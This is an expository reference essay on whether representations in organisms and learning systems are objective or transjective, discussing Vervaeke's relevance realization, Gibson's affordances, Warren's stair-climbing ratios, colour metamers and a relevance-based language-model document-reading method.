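# Whether Representations Are Objective or Transjective: Knower and Known in Learning Systems

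## What objective, subjective and transjective mean for a representation

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. Animals and people have such states and, on many accounts, so do some machines. One long-standing view holds that a good representation mirrors structure that is there whoever looks. A rival view holds that representations are transjective, which means that they arise from the relation between an agent and its environment and belong to neither alone. (An agent, here, is anything that acts in pursuit of goals: a bacterium, a person, perhaps a robot.)

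Suppose someone walks down a familiar staircase in the dark, expects one more step, and brings a foot down hard on flat floor. Some state inside the walker represented another step below, and that content was false. The walker also used the state, by shifting weight in response to it. A bruise from last week's fall carries information about the stairs too, but people don't use bruises to guide their movements, so it represents nothing. How a state comes to have one content rather than another is a hard question with several competing answers.

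The staircase illustrates the whole dispute. A stair is a step for a creature with legs of roughly human length, but a wall for an ant. Whether there was one more stair, however, did not depend on the walker.

### Internal states in an artificial network

An artificial neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation.

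Suppose the network has to tell photographs of stairs from photographs of ramps. Its weights start out random, so its first answers are guesses. To train it, engineers show it a photograph and compute the loss, a number that measures how far its answer is from the right one. The training program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. After many rounds, the network can sort photographs it wasn't trained on. Nobody wrote a rule for stairs into it. Whatever it relies on was formed in the weights during training and appears in the activations each photograph produces.

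An activation may run to thousands of numbers with no labels on them. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from those numbers. If the property is the count of steps in the picture, the researchers freeze the network's weights, run through it photographs whose steps they have already counted, and record the activation *h* of one layer each time. Then they fit a formula, often one as plain as

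$$\hat{n} = w \cdot h + b$$

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant and $\hat{n}$ is the estimated count. If the formula gets the count right on photographs that played no part in the fitting, the activations carry information about the count.

Like the bruise, the network can carry information without using it. It might sort its photographs by the slant of a handrail and carry the step count only as a by-product, and the probe would still succeed. A second limit matters more for the present question. The researchers choose which property to probe for, so finding step counts cannot establish that the network divides up its pictures by counting steps.

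*A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition*, which argues for a subjective account, says that artificial intelligence research traditionally took the objective view. The field treated perception as a description of the world as it truly is, and the perceiver's own characteristics as biases to reduce. The paper finds the same view implicit in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), where the goal is to learn the "correct" function for the data. It grants that this view suits tasks with clear criteria of correctness. Distinguishing stairs from ramps is such a task, but only because someone chose those two categories beforehand.

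### Where the word "transjective" comes from

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, of the University of Toronto, brought the word "transjective" into use. His lecture series began on 22 January 2019 with *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis 1* (Vervaeke, 2019), and he proposed the term in the thirty-first lecture, *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. The thread list on *Ep. 15*, a page of a forum that followed the series, suggests that the thirty-first lecture dates from August 2019. Vervaeke may not have been the first to coin the word. *John Vervaeke's Transjectivity* (Sweeny, 2020) credits him with inventing it, and no earlier use in this sense has come to light, but its Latin parts are common and someone may well have combined them before.

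The lecture is about relevance: what makes some features of a situation matter to a creature while it ignores the rest. Vervaeke rejects two answers. The one he calls empiricist has the creature detect a relevance that already sits in the objects. The one he calls romantic has it project relevance onto them. Against both he sets the case of a great white shark, which seems superbly adapted until someone puts it in the Sahara, where it dies within minutes. Adaptedness, then, is a relation between the shark and its surroundings. A bottle is graspable in the same way, because of how it and a hand fit together. Vervaeke's name for the process by which an agent comes to treat some features as mattering is relevance realization, and he chose "realization" for its double meaning of making real and becoming aware. (The theory is older than the lecture; he had published it in 2012 with Timothy Lillicrap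 and Blake Richards.)

Vervaeke calls the transjective relation real. A bottle is graspable for an adult's hand but not for a newborn's, regardless of anyone's opinion, so "transjective" does not mean "subjective". He applies the word to relevance, and extending it to representations is a further step that needs its own argument.

Later writers have used "transjective" in ways that the shark and the bottle do not support. Sweeny takes it to mean that relationship is much more real than subject and object. But a grip needs both a hand and a bottle, and it is hard to see how it could be more real than they are. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), a paper on how translators work, treats the transjective as incompatible with representation because, it argues, representations sharply divide the mind that holds them from the world they depict. If so, "transjective representation" would be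 a contradiction in terms.

A hard division is probably not right. *Lifeworld Analysis*, a paper on how agents exploit the order of their everyday surroundings, describes deictic representation, in which an agent represents a thing by the agent's relation to it. A driver can represent a flashlight as the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car, without needing to think of it as item 13 in an inventory of flashlights. This internal state stands for something, the driver uses it, and its content refers to the driver.

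### The paramecium and the porpoise

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, with Vervaeke among the co-authors, give the word a definition. What is relevant to an organism, they write, is "never an entirely subjective or objective feature". It is transjective: it arises through the interaction of the agent with the world. (They also argue that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms find what is relevant, which is a separate and bolder claim.)

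Their example is a paramecium and a porpoise, which both live in water. The paramecium is a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs. At its scale, viscosity, the internal friction of the fluid, matters most, and the creature has to drill its way through something like syrup. The porpoise feels almost none of that friction. It has to deal with the flow of water around a large moving body, and its streamlined shape and flippers are suited to that.

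Physicists have a number for this difference, the Reynolds number, which compares the tendency of moving fluid to keep moving with the friction that slows it:

$$Re = \frac{\rho v L}{\mu}$$

Here ρ is the fluid's density, μ its viscosity, *v* the swimmer's speed and *L* its length. In round figures, a paramecium 0.2 millimetres long, swimming at a millimetre a second, has a Reynolds number of about 0.2. A porpoise 1.5 metres long, cruising at 1.5 metres a second, has one of about two million. At a low Reynolds number, friction outweighs momentum, so a paramecium halts almost at once when it stops beating its hairs. A porpoise glides on after it stops beating its tail, because momentum outweighs friction when the number is high.

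Two of the four symbols describe the water and are the same for both animals, while the other two describe the swimmer. The number is a very clear case of a transjective quantity because it can't be calculated without both pairs. Anyone with a ruler, a stopwatch and a table of fluid properties can work it out.

### Four things that "objective" can mean

*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) uses "objective" for a judgement from a perspective outside the agent, and "subjective" for one from the agent's own perspective, which is limited by the information it has. This is a sensible distinction between viewpoints, but disputes about representation conflate at least four claims under the word "objective". The classification that follows is this reference's own, not a standard one.

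*A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (2026) uses Ω for the set of all states the universe could be in, down to the smallest detail. An agent can't track individual states and doesn't need to, because most details don't matter for its purposes. Its concepts instead stand for large subsets of Ω. For example, "book" covers all the states in which the book exists, regardless of where Mars is.

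*Objective selection* is the claim that the world alone determines which distinctions a system should draw, that is, which subsets of Ω deserve a concept. Here "the world alone" has to mean the environment without the agent. If it included the agent's body and goals, the claim would be true, but it would also be consistent with everything Vervaeke asserts. The water example is evidence against the claim, because viscosity matters to a paramecium but hardly matters to a porpoise, and nothing in a sea without swimmers ranks one distinction above another.

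*Objective accuracy* is the claim that, once the distinctions are chosen, whether the system applies them correctly depends only on the world. In the notation, the actual state of the universe either lies in the chosen subset or does not. For example, the claim that a swimmer of a given size and speed will halt almost at once when it stops pushing is true of the paramecium and false of the porpoise. The swimmer's body is part of what the claim is about, just as the water is, but the swimmer's goals and opinions have no bearing on the answer. Similarly, "water is syrupy" is incomplete until it specifies a body, as in "water is syrupy for a paramecium", which is true. In its formal logic, *Intransitivity and Vagueness* calls a statement agent-independent if its truth does not vary with the agent who evaluates it. Under that definition, a statement that a particular agent reports something is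 agent-independent, even though it is about an agent.

*Invariance* means staying the same when the viewpoint, sensor or state of the observer changes. Water at a given temperature has the same viscosity whoever measures it, but its syrupiness varies with the swimmer. The Reynolds number stays the same when the units change from metres to feet but differs between a porpoise and a paramecium, so a claim of invariance always needs to specify the change in question. An invariant reading can also be inaccurate, as when a fuel gauge stuck at half reads the same from every seat in the car.

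*Agreement* means that different learners arrive at the same representations, or at ones that translate into each other. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the porpoise's fish-like shape is a product of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Their example concerns bodies, not internal states, but we might also expect large swimmers to register water more like each other than like a paramecium. If so, the water can't fully explain the resemblance, because the paramecium lives in water too. The large swimmers are also similar in size. Learners can also agree and be wrong, as when two people both remember one stair too many and both stumble.

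### A moderate claim and a strong one

The moderate transjective claim is that selection depends on the agent, meaning that its body, goals and surroundings together determine which distinctions it ought to draw. The strong claim is that accuracy also depends on the agent, so even once the distinctions are fixed, there is no agent-independent fact about whether it has applied them correctly. Most disputes over whether representations are objective depend on which claim is at issue, and people often defend the moderate claim and then proceed as if they had established the strong one.

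The moderate claim has much in its favor, and engineers have begun to build on it. *Realize What Matters* (2026) uses relevance realization to guide how very large bodies of text are organized for machine reasoning. It adopts from Vervaeke and others the idea that relevance depends on the task and emerges through continued interaction with the environment, since goals alone do not determine it. Relevance can depend on the task without truth depending on the reader's purposes.

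The water example supports only the moderate claim. It also depends on objective accuracy, because the contrast works only if both animals are in the same substance and that substance really does stop one and let the other glide. Jaeger and colleagues use broader language around the example. They say an organism "brings forth" its own world of meaning and value, which can be read in more than one way.

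*Pragmatic realism*, a paper that tries to reconcile realism with enactivism (the view that cognition is something an organism does by engaging with its surroundings), separates two such readings. On one, subjects literally bring a world into being by cognizing it, which goes further than even the strong claim. On the other, they single out a world from a background that already existed. The paper argues that this second reading is not harmless, although it sounds like the moderate claim. Creatures with different bodies would single out different worlds, and none of them could tell, from its own point of view, how much of any feature came from its own body. This reading would therefore secure the existence of a world, but not its independence from the creatures that single it out. We would also have to explain why differently built creatures seem to deal with the same world.

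A fair reply, in the case of water, is that a porpoise cannot try out being small, but a researcher can drop beads of many sizes into one tank and see which part of the result changes with the bead and which part stays the same. A question that an animal cannot settle from its own experience may therefore still have a definite answer. This reply depends on varying the body while holding the water fixed, and it is less obvious how to do that for colour, which is the paper's own example.

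The flashlight in the car does not support the strong claim, although it seems a better case at first because the driver's own habits help make the representation true. The flashlight is there because the driver puts it back after use and keeps fresh batteries in it, but these habits don't guarantee that it is there on a given night. If a passenger borrowed it last night and hasn't returned it, the driver still represents a flashlight in the car, and the representation is wrong.

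A defender of the strong claim needs a case in which the agent's activity determines what would count as a mistake, which the flashlight example does not provide. The most promising approach is to deny that choosing distinctions and applying them are separate steps. For example, if the agent decides only case by case how quickly a swimmer must halt to have halted "at once", then there is never a point at which the subset of Ω is already fixed and the facts determine whether the agent is right.

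## The argument from relevance

The moderate claim is about all agents, and the paramecium and the porpoise are only two. A general argument for it starts from how hard it is for any agent to work out what matters. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards argued in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012) that explaining how agents do this is a pervasive problem in cognitive science, and that it was becoming the test of what counts as cognitive. Jaeger and colleagues extended the argument from people to every organism, including bacteria, and also drew a much bolder conclusion from it about what computers can never do.

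A household robot that carries a mug of tea from the kitchen to the living room causes many side effects. The tea sloshes and cools, the kitchen has one mug fewer, a shadow crosses the carpet, and the floorboards flex slightly. Only the sloshing and perhaps the cooling matter. According to *Ep. 29*, a listener's notes on one of Vervaeke's lectures, robotics is hard because side effects multiply as soon as a machine acts, and the machine has to pick out the relevant ones. A robot that checked every side effect for relevance would never finish checking, so it would never deliver the tea.

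### The steps of the argument

Jaeger and colleagues don't number their premises, but the argument comes down to this:

1. Any situation has indefinitely many features, so nobody can list them all in advance.
2. No property is common to all the features that are relevant in one situation or another.
3. A search for the relevant features therefore needs a frame before it starts: a goal, a set of candidates and a set of possible actions.
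4. Choosing a frame already means deciding what is relevant. If another search makes that choice, it needs a frame of its own, and so on without end.
5. So something other than search has to supply the frame, and that is the agent, with its particular goals and body. Relevance depends on the agent.

Even a short list of features is hard to search, because there are $2^n$ ways to choose which of *n* features to take into account. A computer that tested a million selections a second would need about thirteen days for forty features and more than 36,000 years for sixty. Jaeger and colleagues think the real problem is worse, because nobody can give the robot a list in the first place. One can always describe a kitchen in more detail or divide it up differently. Artificial intelligence researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes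 it as the impossibility of examining every potentially relevant sequence of events in a realistically complex world.

*Ep. 30*, notes on another of the lectures, records Vervaeke drawing on John Stuart Mill to argue that a science needs categories whose members are alike enough that studying some of them tells us about the rest. Relevant things don't seem to share an essence the way triangles do, since a draught matters to someone carrying a candle but hardly matters to someone carrying tea. Vervaeke concludes that there can't be a scientific theory of relevance, although there can be one of how creatures realize it.

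Rules of thumb don't avoid the problem, because the robot has to judge which rules suit its job. Ignoring shadows, for instance, would be a bad rule for a photographer's assistant. To recognize which kind of job it has, the robot must pick out the job's relevant features. Jaeger and colleagues make the same complaint about Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classic theory of problem solving, in which a problem consists of a starting state, a goal state, permitted actions and constraints. They accept that a computer can search once someone has specified all of these, but they think most of the difficulty lies in specifying them.

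### Fitness and opponent processing

Darwin faced a similar difficulty. Fit animals have no trait in common. Dark wings, for example, hide a moth on sooty bark but expose it on clean bark. Biologists still explain fitness by describing the process that produces it, and Vervaeke wants to explain relevance the same way. Jaeger and colleagues add that both notions are comparative. One moth is fitter than another in a given wood, and one feature is more relevant than another in a given situation.

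For relevance, the process is opponent processing. Two tendencies that pull in opposite directions act on the same behaviour, and the balance between them shifts with circumstances. Jaeger and colleagues mention a bacterium that meets a rising concentration of sugar in the same place as a toxin. In a toy version, let *s* and *t* be the strengths of the sugar and toxin signals, and let the cell swim on whenever

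$$d = a s - b t$$

is positive. The weights *a* and *b* depend on the state of the cell. If *s* is 3 and *t* is 2, a starving cell with weights 2 and 1 gets *d* = 4 and swims on, while a well-fed cell with weights 1 and 2 gets *d* = −1 and turns away. A cell that only pursued sugar would poison itself, and one that only avoided toxins would starve.

Vervaeke cares most about the opposition between efficiency and resiliency, that is, between economizing on resources and keeping enough in reserve to cope with surprises. In *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* he calls these logistical norms and contrasts them with the norms of truth and validity. This concession matters here because, if logistical norms govern which features an agent attends to, showing that attention depends on the agent does not show whether truth does too.

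### What follows about representations

Relevance does seem to depend on the agent, but the regress doesn't establish this. The regress concerns how an agent could find the relevant features, while objective selection is a claim about what makes them relevant. Even if the world came with one correct list of things that matter, the same for every creature, an agent that had to search for the list might still need frame after frame. Better evidence against objective selection is that changing the goal changes which features matter, even when the kitchen stays the same. A thirsty guest cares about the mug's temperature, while a detective cares about the fingerprints on it.

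The claim that relevant features have nothing in common is also exaggerated, because each of them affects whether some agent reaches some goal. Jaeger and colleagues nearly say so when they call relevance a function of the organism's goals and of how the situation promotes or impedes them. This common property is a relation, so it fits the moderate transjective claim well. But once the goal and the body are fixed, physics determines whether the tea will spill at a given speed, and the robot can be wrong about it.

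Jaeger and colleagues need there to be such mistakes, because they define a cognitive system as an agent that can take its world to be a certain way whether or not the world is that way. (They think bacteria are too simple to be wrong in this sense, although bacteria can fail to find food.) That definition makes no sense without objective accuracy, so the argument from relevance does not support the strong claim.

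### The further claim that no algorithm can do it

Jaeger and colleagues also conclude that relevance realization is not a computation. They define an algorithm as a finite set of symbols encoding operations for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. They say an algorithm operates in a "small world", where someone has already specified which things and relations exist (its ontology), whereas organisms live in a large world, where no one has specified this. Relevance realization turns large-world problems into small-world ones, and an algorithm can't do this because it needs a small-world problem before it can start.

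Their second reason concerns goals. A living cell makes the enzymes that make its other parts, including more enzymes, and it dies if this cycle stops. The cell therefore has a goal of its own, to keep going. A program has only the goals that somebody gave it. Jaeger and colleagues argue that since nothing is good or bad for the program, nothing can be relevant to it. They allow that programs can imitate parts of what organisms do, but insist that no program will ever imitate all of it.

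The regress can't be what separates organisms from programs. If every frame needed an earlier one, no bacterium could ever start swimming. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a bacterium can swim because it inherited an automatism, shaped by its ancestors' trial and error, that treats sugar as good and toxins as bad. But a frame that an engineer builds in stops the regress just as well. A robot whose arm automatically keeps mugs level doesn't need to work out that spilling matters. So the regress refutes the idea that an agent reasons its way to every frame it uses, which people can't do any more than machines can.

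One possible answer is that evolution does not search a fixed space. According to the 2024 paper, organisms and their surroundings keep changing each other, so new possibilities appear that nobody could have listed beforehand. This is plausible, but it concerns what we can list or predict, and a process that is unpredictable in that sense can still follow an algorithm at every step.

The appeal to Kurt Gödel has the same problem. Gödel proved that in any consistent formal system whose axioms a computer could list, and which contains enough arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that if even mathematics can't be completely formalized, it isn't surprising that the large world can't be. But the theorem is an analogy for this claim and doesn't support it, because it is about what axioms can prove and doesn't imply that any process in nature departs from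 an algorithm. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. A laptop can compute each step exactly, yet no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's work would give the argument more support, if he was right. He called a system closed to efficient causation when everything in it that makes something is also made by something in it, as with the enzymes, and he held that no algorithmic model could capture such a system completely. Jaeger and colleagues regard this as rigorously shown. But Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart had argued in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009) that this kind of closure can be written in the lambda calculus, a standard formalism for computable functions.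 Their argument removes the apparent proof but doesn't refute the conclusion, because they left open whether life has other properties that resist computation.

### Replies, rivals and allies

The only direct reply found so far is an undated review on Amahury López-Díaz's blog. He objects that the 2024 paper considers only conventional computers. He thinks a computational account can deal with relevance if computation includes any procedure that turns input into output by rules, even when the rules can change and the steps need not run in sequence. He concludes that life is hypercomputational, meaning that it computes things no Turing machine can.

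This concedes the main point, since Jaeger and colleagues mention the Turing machine in their definition of an algorithm. Running steps in parallel doesn't help either, because an ordinary computer can imitate a set of parallel machines by running a step of each in turn. López-Díaz's review is more effective where it cites work by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues on systems that keep evolving new forms without limit. According to that work, such systems must be undecidable, which means that no general method can predict where they will go. So we should expect a computational system that evolves this way to be unpredictable. Jaeger and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply.

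Others have tried to do what the 2024 paper rules out. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) offers a formal treatment of relevance realization, and one of its results concerns which rule a learner should keep when several fit everything seen so far. Suppose that *n* statements remain unseen, that a rule allows *k* of them, and that every possible set of further correct answers is equally likely. The chance that the rule stays correct is then

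$$\frac{2^k}{2^n}$$

With ten unseen statements, a rule that allows eight has one chance in four of generalizing and a rule that allows five has one in thirty-two, so the learner should keep the rule that excludes least. The result is precise, but its proof assumes a finite vocabulary. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly say that whoever chose the vocabulary had already done the hard part.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes the same side for different reasons. It argues that computation is a description an observer applies to a physical system, and that consciousness depends on physical processes that organize and maintain themselves. If so, simulating a cell doesn't produce a cell, just as simulating rain doesn't make a desk wet. But the 2024 paper claims that the simulation must leave something out, and that doesn't follow from this argument.

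### What a programmer supplies

Jaeger and colleagues say that an external programmer has to provide an algorithm's ontology, and that this holds for machine learning even where the framing is "indirect and implicit". This is partly true of a trained network. Engineers choose the input format, the arrangement of layers and the loss, but not the distinctions that form in between. For the network that sorts stairs from ramps, these might include the slant of a handrail. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which draws on Vervaeke and on the 2024 paper, describes a language model (a network trained to continue text) as selecting its next steps by predicting the most plausible continuations, but no programmer wrote down what makes a continuation plausible.

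A network can form distinctions that its programmers never supplied, unless "supplied" includes everything implicit in the input format and the loss. In that broad sense, evolution also supplies the bacterium's distinctions, since the bacterium can respond only to chemicals for which its genes provide receptors.

Goals are a harder case, because engineers do choose the loss. But an agent can find what is relevant to someone else's goal without having a goal of its own. An accountant can tell which receipts matter for a client's tax return without caring how much tax the client pays. Her own needs may explain why she turns up to work, but they don't determine which receipts matter. Where a goal comes from is therefore a separate question from whether an agent can tell what is relevant to it, and the 2024 paper treats them as one.

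The difference in origin may still be real. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build on the 2024 paper and agree that a thermostat and a cell differ in where their norms come from, even though both can return to a stable state after a disturbance. But they treat internal purpose as one diagnostic dimension among several, and say it is not enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. They also warn against treating agency as a primitive that appears once matter is alive. They ask instead which organization produces agency and which interventions would show that a system lacks it. This framing is better because an experiment could count against the answer.

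### A method for language models

In September 2026, a group at the University of Washington turned relevance realization into a program called R3Con. *Realize What Matters* describes how it runs a language model over collections of documents too large for the model to read at once. The paper uses the example of Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, and asks how many people the count killed on his voyage to England and during his stay. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. The captain's log mentions his plan to tie his hands to the wheel. Neither document alone establishes who died, and only someone who has also seen the cutting can tell why the log entry matters.

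R3Con therefore goes through the documents in rounds. In round *i*, the model *M* writes a short summary of what document $D_k$ contributes to the task *T*, with the other documents' summaries from the previous round in view:

$$R_k^{(i)} = M\left(T, D_k, \{R_j^{(i-1)} : j \neq k\}\right)$$

The summaries start out empty, and two rounds are standard. The model then proposes a structure to suit the task, here a record of each death with the victim, the cause and the evidence. It goes back to the original documents to fill in the structure, then writes small programs to query the result.

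The researchers compared R3Con with nine other systems on two benchmarks, CorpusQA and Loong, whose questions require combining information from many documents. All the systems used the same 35-billion-parameter model, except MemAgent, which has its own. Another language model marked the answers.

| System | How it handles the documents | CorpusQA (% correct) | Loong (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
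| RAPTOR | builds layers of ever more abstract summaries | 12.06 | 12.12 |
| ReadAgent | keeps a memory in the form of text | 37.23 | 24.49 |
| MemAgent | updates a text memory as it reads | 7.90 | 13.63 |
| HippoRAG2 | builds a graph | 10.94 | 10.06 |
| LinearRAG | builds a graph | 9.42 | 6.04 |
| StructRAG | chooses among several structures | 50.76 | 23.72 |
| CodeAgent | writes code to explore them | 23.69 | 29.01 |
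| RLM | lets the model call itself on parts of the job | 27.38 | 28.96 |
| A-RAG | gives the model several search tools | 10.33 | 9.55 |
| R3Con | follows the steps above | 70.64 | 37.43 |

R3Con's lead is large overall but uneven. On Loong's legal cases it practically tied with CodeAgent, scoring 24.29 per cent to CodeAgent's 24.26. On CorpusQA, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 70 per cent to R3Con's 71 when it used the much stronger model Claude Sonnet 5. R3Con's advantage there was mostly its lower cost, $439 against $1,625 for Claude Code.

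In *Realize What Matters*, removing the summarizing rounds lowered accuracy by 18 points on CorpusQA and by 13 on Loong, so reading with the task in mind clearly helps. According to the theory of relevance realization, relevance also emerges through repeated interaction, but the paper's evidence for this is weaker. The researchers report that using fewer rounds lowered accuracy only slightly. The standard is two rounds, so fewer means one, in which the model summarizes every document without having seen anything about the others. Some interaction remains, because the model rereads each document with all the summaries at hand when it fills in the structure. But the repeated rounds, which apply the theory most directly, seem to contribute rather little on these tests.

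R3Con counts against the idea that a programmer must specify the categories in advance, since the model devised a new structure for each task. But it isn't evidence about where goals come from, because in every trial a user supplied *T* and the benchmark determined what counted as success. Jaeger and colleagues could accept every number in the table and say that the program had served other people's goals in a small world. A score of zero wouldn't have helped their case either, because plenty of people would do badly on CorpusQA and nobody would conclude that they have no goals of their own.

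## Affordances, colour and perceptual constancy

There are two well-known arguments that perception itself is relational, one based on what an animal can do with its surroundings and the other on colour. Both are arguments against the view that an agent's goals may determine what it attends to while its senses still show it each thing as it is.

The psychologist James J. Gibson made up the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. His first example in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, is the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but whether the surface supports an animal depends on how they compare with that particular animal.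 A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a cow. A supporting surface that is also knee-high is a seat, but a seat at a child's knee height is too low for an adult.

Gibson wrote that an affordance "cuts across the dichotomy of subjective-objective". Vervaeke's transjective relation is much the same idea forty years later, and his graspable bottle resembles Gibson's example of a five-inch cube that a hand can grasp and a ten-inch cube that it can't.

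Affordances don't change with an animal's needs. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka argued that a postbox invites someone to post a letter only when that person has a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox affords posting letters to anyone who writes them in a place with a postal system. The person's needs affect only whether they notice this. Affordances therefore differ from relevance. The thirsty guest and the detective care about different features of the mug, but it affords drinking to both.

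Gibson also thought that people sometimes get affordances wrong. Someone mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. In an experiment by Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, infants would not crawl onto a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop, although it would have held them. If perceiving an affordance created it, neither would be a mistake.

### Warren's stairs

William Warren quantified the idea in *Perceiving Affordances* (1984). According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, he asked a group of short people and a group of tall people to judge whether they could climb steps of different heights. He then looked for the critical step, which people judged climbable half the time. It was higher for the tall group, but when Warren divided its height by leg length, the difference between the groups disappeared. In both groups, the critical step was about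 0.88 of leg length.

Warren also had a model of the body that predicted where the boundary should be:

$$R_c = L + L_U - L_L$$

Here $R_c$ is the critical height, *L* the length of the leg, and $L_U$ and $L_L$ the lengths of the upper and lower leg. The hip of someone standing on one leg is roughly *L* above the ground. If the person folds the other leg as far as it will go, the knee rises above the hip by the length of the upper leg, and the foot hangs below the knee by the length of the lower leg. Suppose a leg is 80 centimetres long, with 35.2 above the knee and 44.8 below. Then $R_c$ is 70.4 centimetres, or 0.88 of the leg's length. A 75-centimetre step is too high for this person but not for someone with the same proportions and a 90-centimetre leg.

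The ratio is relative to a body, yet anyone can measure it. *Climbability*, a teaching page that wrongly describes the task as sitting, explains that Warren found leg length by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height. This takes only a tape measure, and the result doesn't depend on the measurer's own leg length. The ratio also has no units. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026), a paper on parking, makes the same point about doorways, where the width of the opening divided by the width of the body gives a unitless number that can mark the boundary between fitting through and getting stuck.

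Gibson went too far when he wrote that we can't measure an affordance the way we measure things in physics. He meant that an affordance has to be measured relative to the animal, but physics uses relative measurements too. Physicists often divide one length by another, and the Reynolds number is relative to the swimmer.

A single critical ratio does simplify matters. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, point out that people don't perform an action the same way every time, so at some heights or widths they sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Researchers have put the boundary at success on 50, 67 or 75 per cent of attempts, and the choice is arbitrary. Franchak and Adolph replace it with a curve. For walking straight through an opening of width *w*, the chance of success is

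$$P(w) = \Phi\left(\frac{w - m}{s}\right)$$

where *m* is the width at which a person succeeds half the time, *s* measures how much the performance varies, and Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the proportion of a bell curve lying below a given point. They fitted the curve to a narrow-shouldered woman and a broad-shouldered man. For her *m* was 46.6 centimetres, and for him it was 55.2. At 50 centimetres she would get through practically every time and he practically never would.

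The agent's side of the relation includes skill as well as size. Franchak and Adolph pooled data on 178 infants walking down slopes. How long an infant had been walking accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the slopes they could manage, whereas age accounted for 41 per cent.

Whether an action is possible is still a matter of fact. Franchak and Adolph call affordances "the objective truth about whether an action is possible or not", and treat perceiving them as a separate matter. Leonard Mark's *Eyeheight-Scaled Information about Affordances* (1987) shows that people can misjudge an affordance. Mark had people wear ten-centimetre blocks under their feet, which changed what they could do. Their judgements were off at first, then improved as they got used to the blocks. Mark could check these judgements because what people could do was a fact about the blocks, their legs and the steps.

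Affordances support objective accuracy but count against objective selection, because nothing in a staircase without climbers makes a height of 70 centimetres more important than one of 60. They are invariant when the units, the person measuring or the climber's wishes change, but not when the climber's body does.

Gibson's followers disagree about where an affordance is. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, some think it is a disposition of the environment that needs a matching ability in the animal, much as sugar is soluble but needs water to dissolve. Others think it is a property of the animal and environment together. Both camps would accept Warren's number, so his experiment isn't evidence for one view over the other.

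Gibson thought that the light reaching an animal carries enough information about what the animal can do, and that the animal picks this up directly, without representing it internally. Warren's results don't establish this, because someone who estimated the height of a step and compared it with their remembered leg length would produce the same ratio. If people do represent steps, the experiment suggests that part of the representation's content is "climbable for me", which refers to the climber as well as the step.

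### Colour and the number of receptors

The strong transjective claim seems more plausible for colour, because we can measure a step with a tape measure but have no obvious equivalent for red.

Light from a surface is a mixture of wavelengths, and its spectrum is a record of how much of each it contains. A human eye with ordinary colour vision has three types of cone, the receptors that make colour vision possible. Each type sums up the whole spectrum in one number:

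$$R_i = \int S_i(\lambda)\,E(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

*E*(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ, and $S_i(\lambda)$ is how sensitive receptor type *i* is to it. The integral adds up the products over all wavelengths. Because the result is only three numbers, very different spectra can give the same three and look alike. Such spectra are called metamers. A phone screen, for example, shows a yellow lemon by mixing red and green light, with very little of the light that looks yellow by itself.

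In a toy version with only four bands of wavelength, receptor S responds to band 1, M to bands 2 and 3, and L to bands 3 and 4.

| Light | Amount in bands 1, 2, 3, 4 | S | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2, 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A creature with all three receptors can't tell A from B, but it can tell both from C. A creature with only S and M can't tell any of them apart. If we add a fourth receptor that responds to band 3 alone, all three lights look different. Among real animals, dogs and most other mammals have two types of cone, while many birds and fish have four, often including one that responds to ultraviolet.

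Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch made this the centre of their argument in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They reject the view that colours are out there waiting for an eye to recover them, and also the view that a brain projects them onto a colourless world. Their position is that organisms enact colours: colours come about through a long history in which a kind of body and its surroundings shaped each other. Part of their evidence is that the way colours are organized has no counterpart in light. People never see a reddish green, for example, although red and green light mix perfectly well. The visual system compares the signals from different cones, and as a result red and green exclude each other. (They also draw on an experiment with active and passive kittens to argue that seeing depends on moving.)

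*The Embodied Mind* uses bees and flowers as its example of a shared history. Bees see ultraviolet, many flowers have ultraviolet patterns, and the book treats the two as having evolved together. The history was probably more one-sided, with flowers adapting to eyes that already existed. Lars Chittka argued in *Does Bee Color Vision Predate the Evolution of Flower Color?* (1996) that the ancestors of bees had the same visual receptors before there were flowers, since related animals that don't visit flowers have similar ones. This history still fits the idea that organisms shape the world they live in, but bee vision owes less to flowers than the example suggests.

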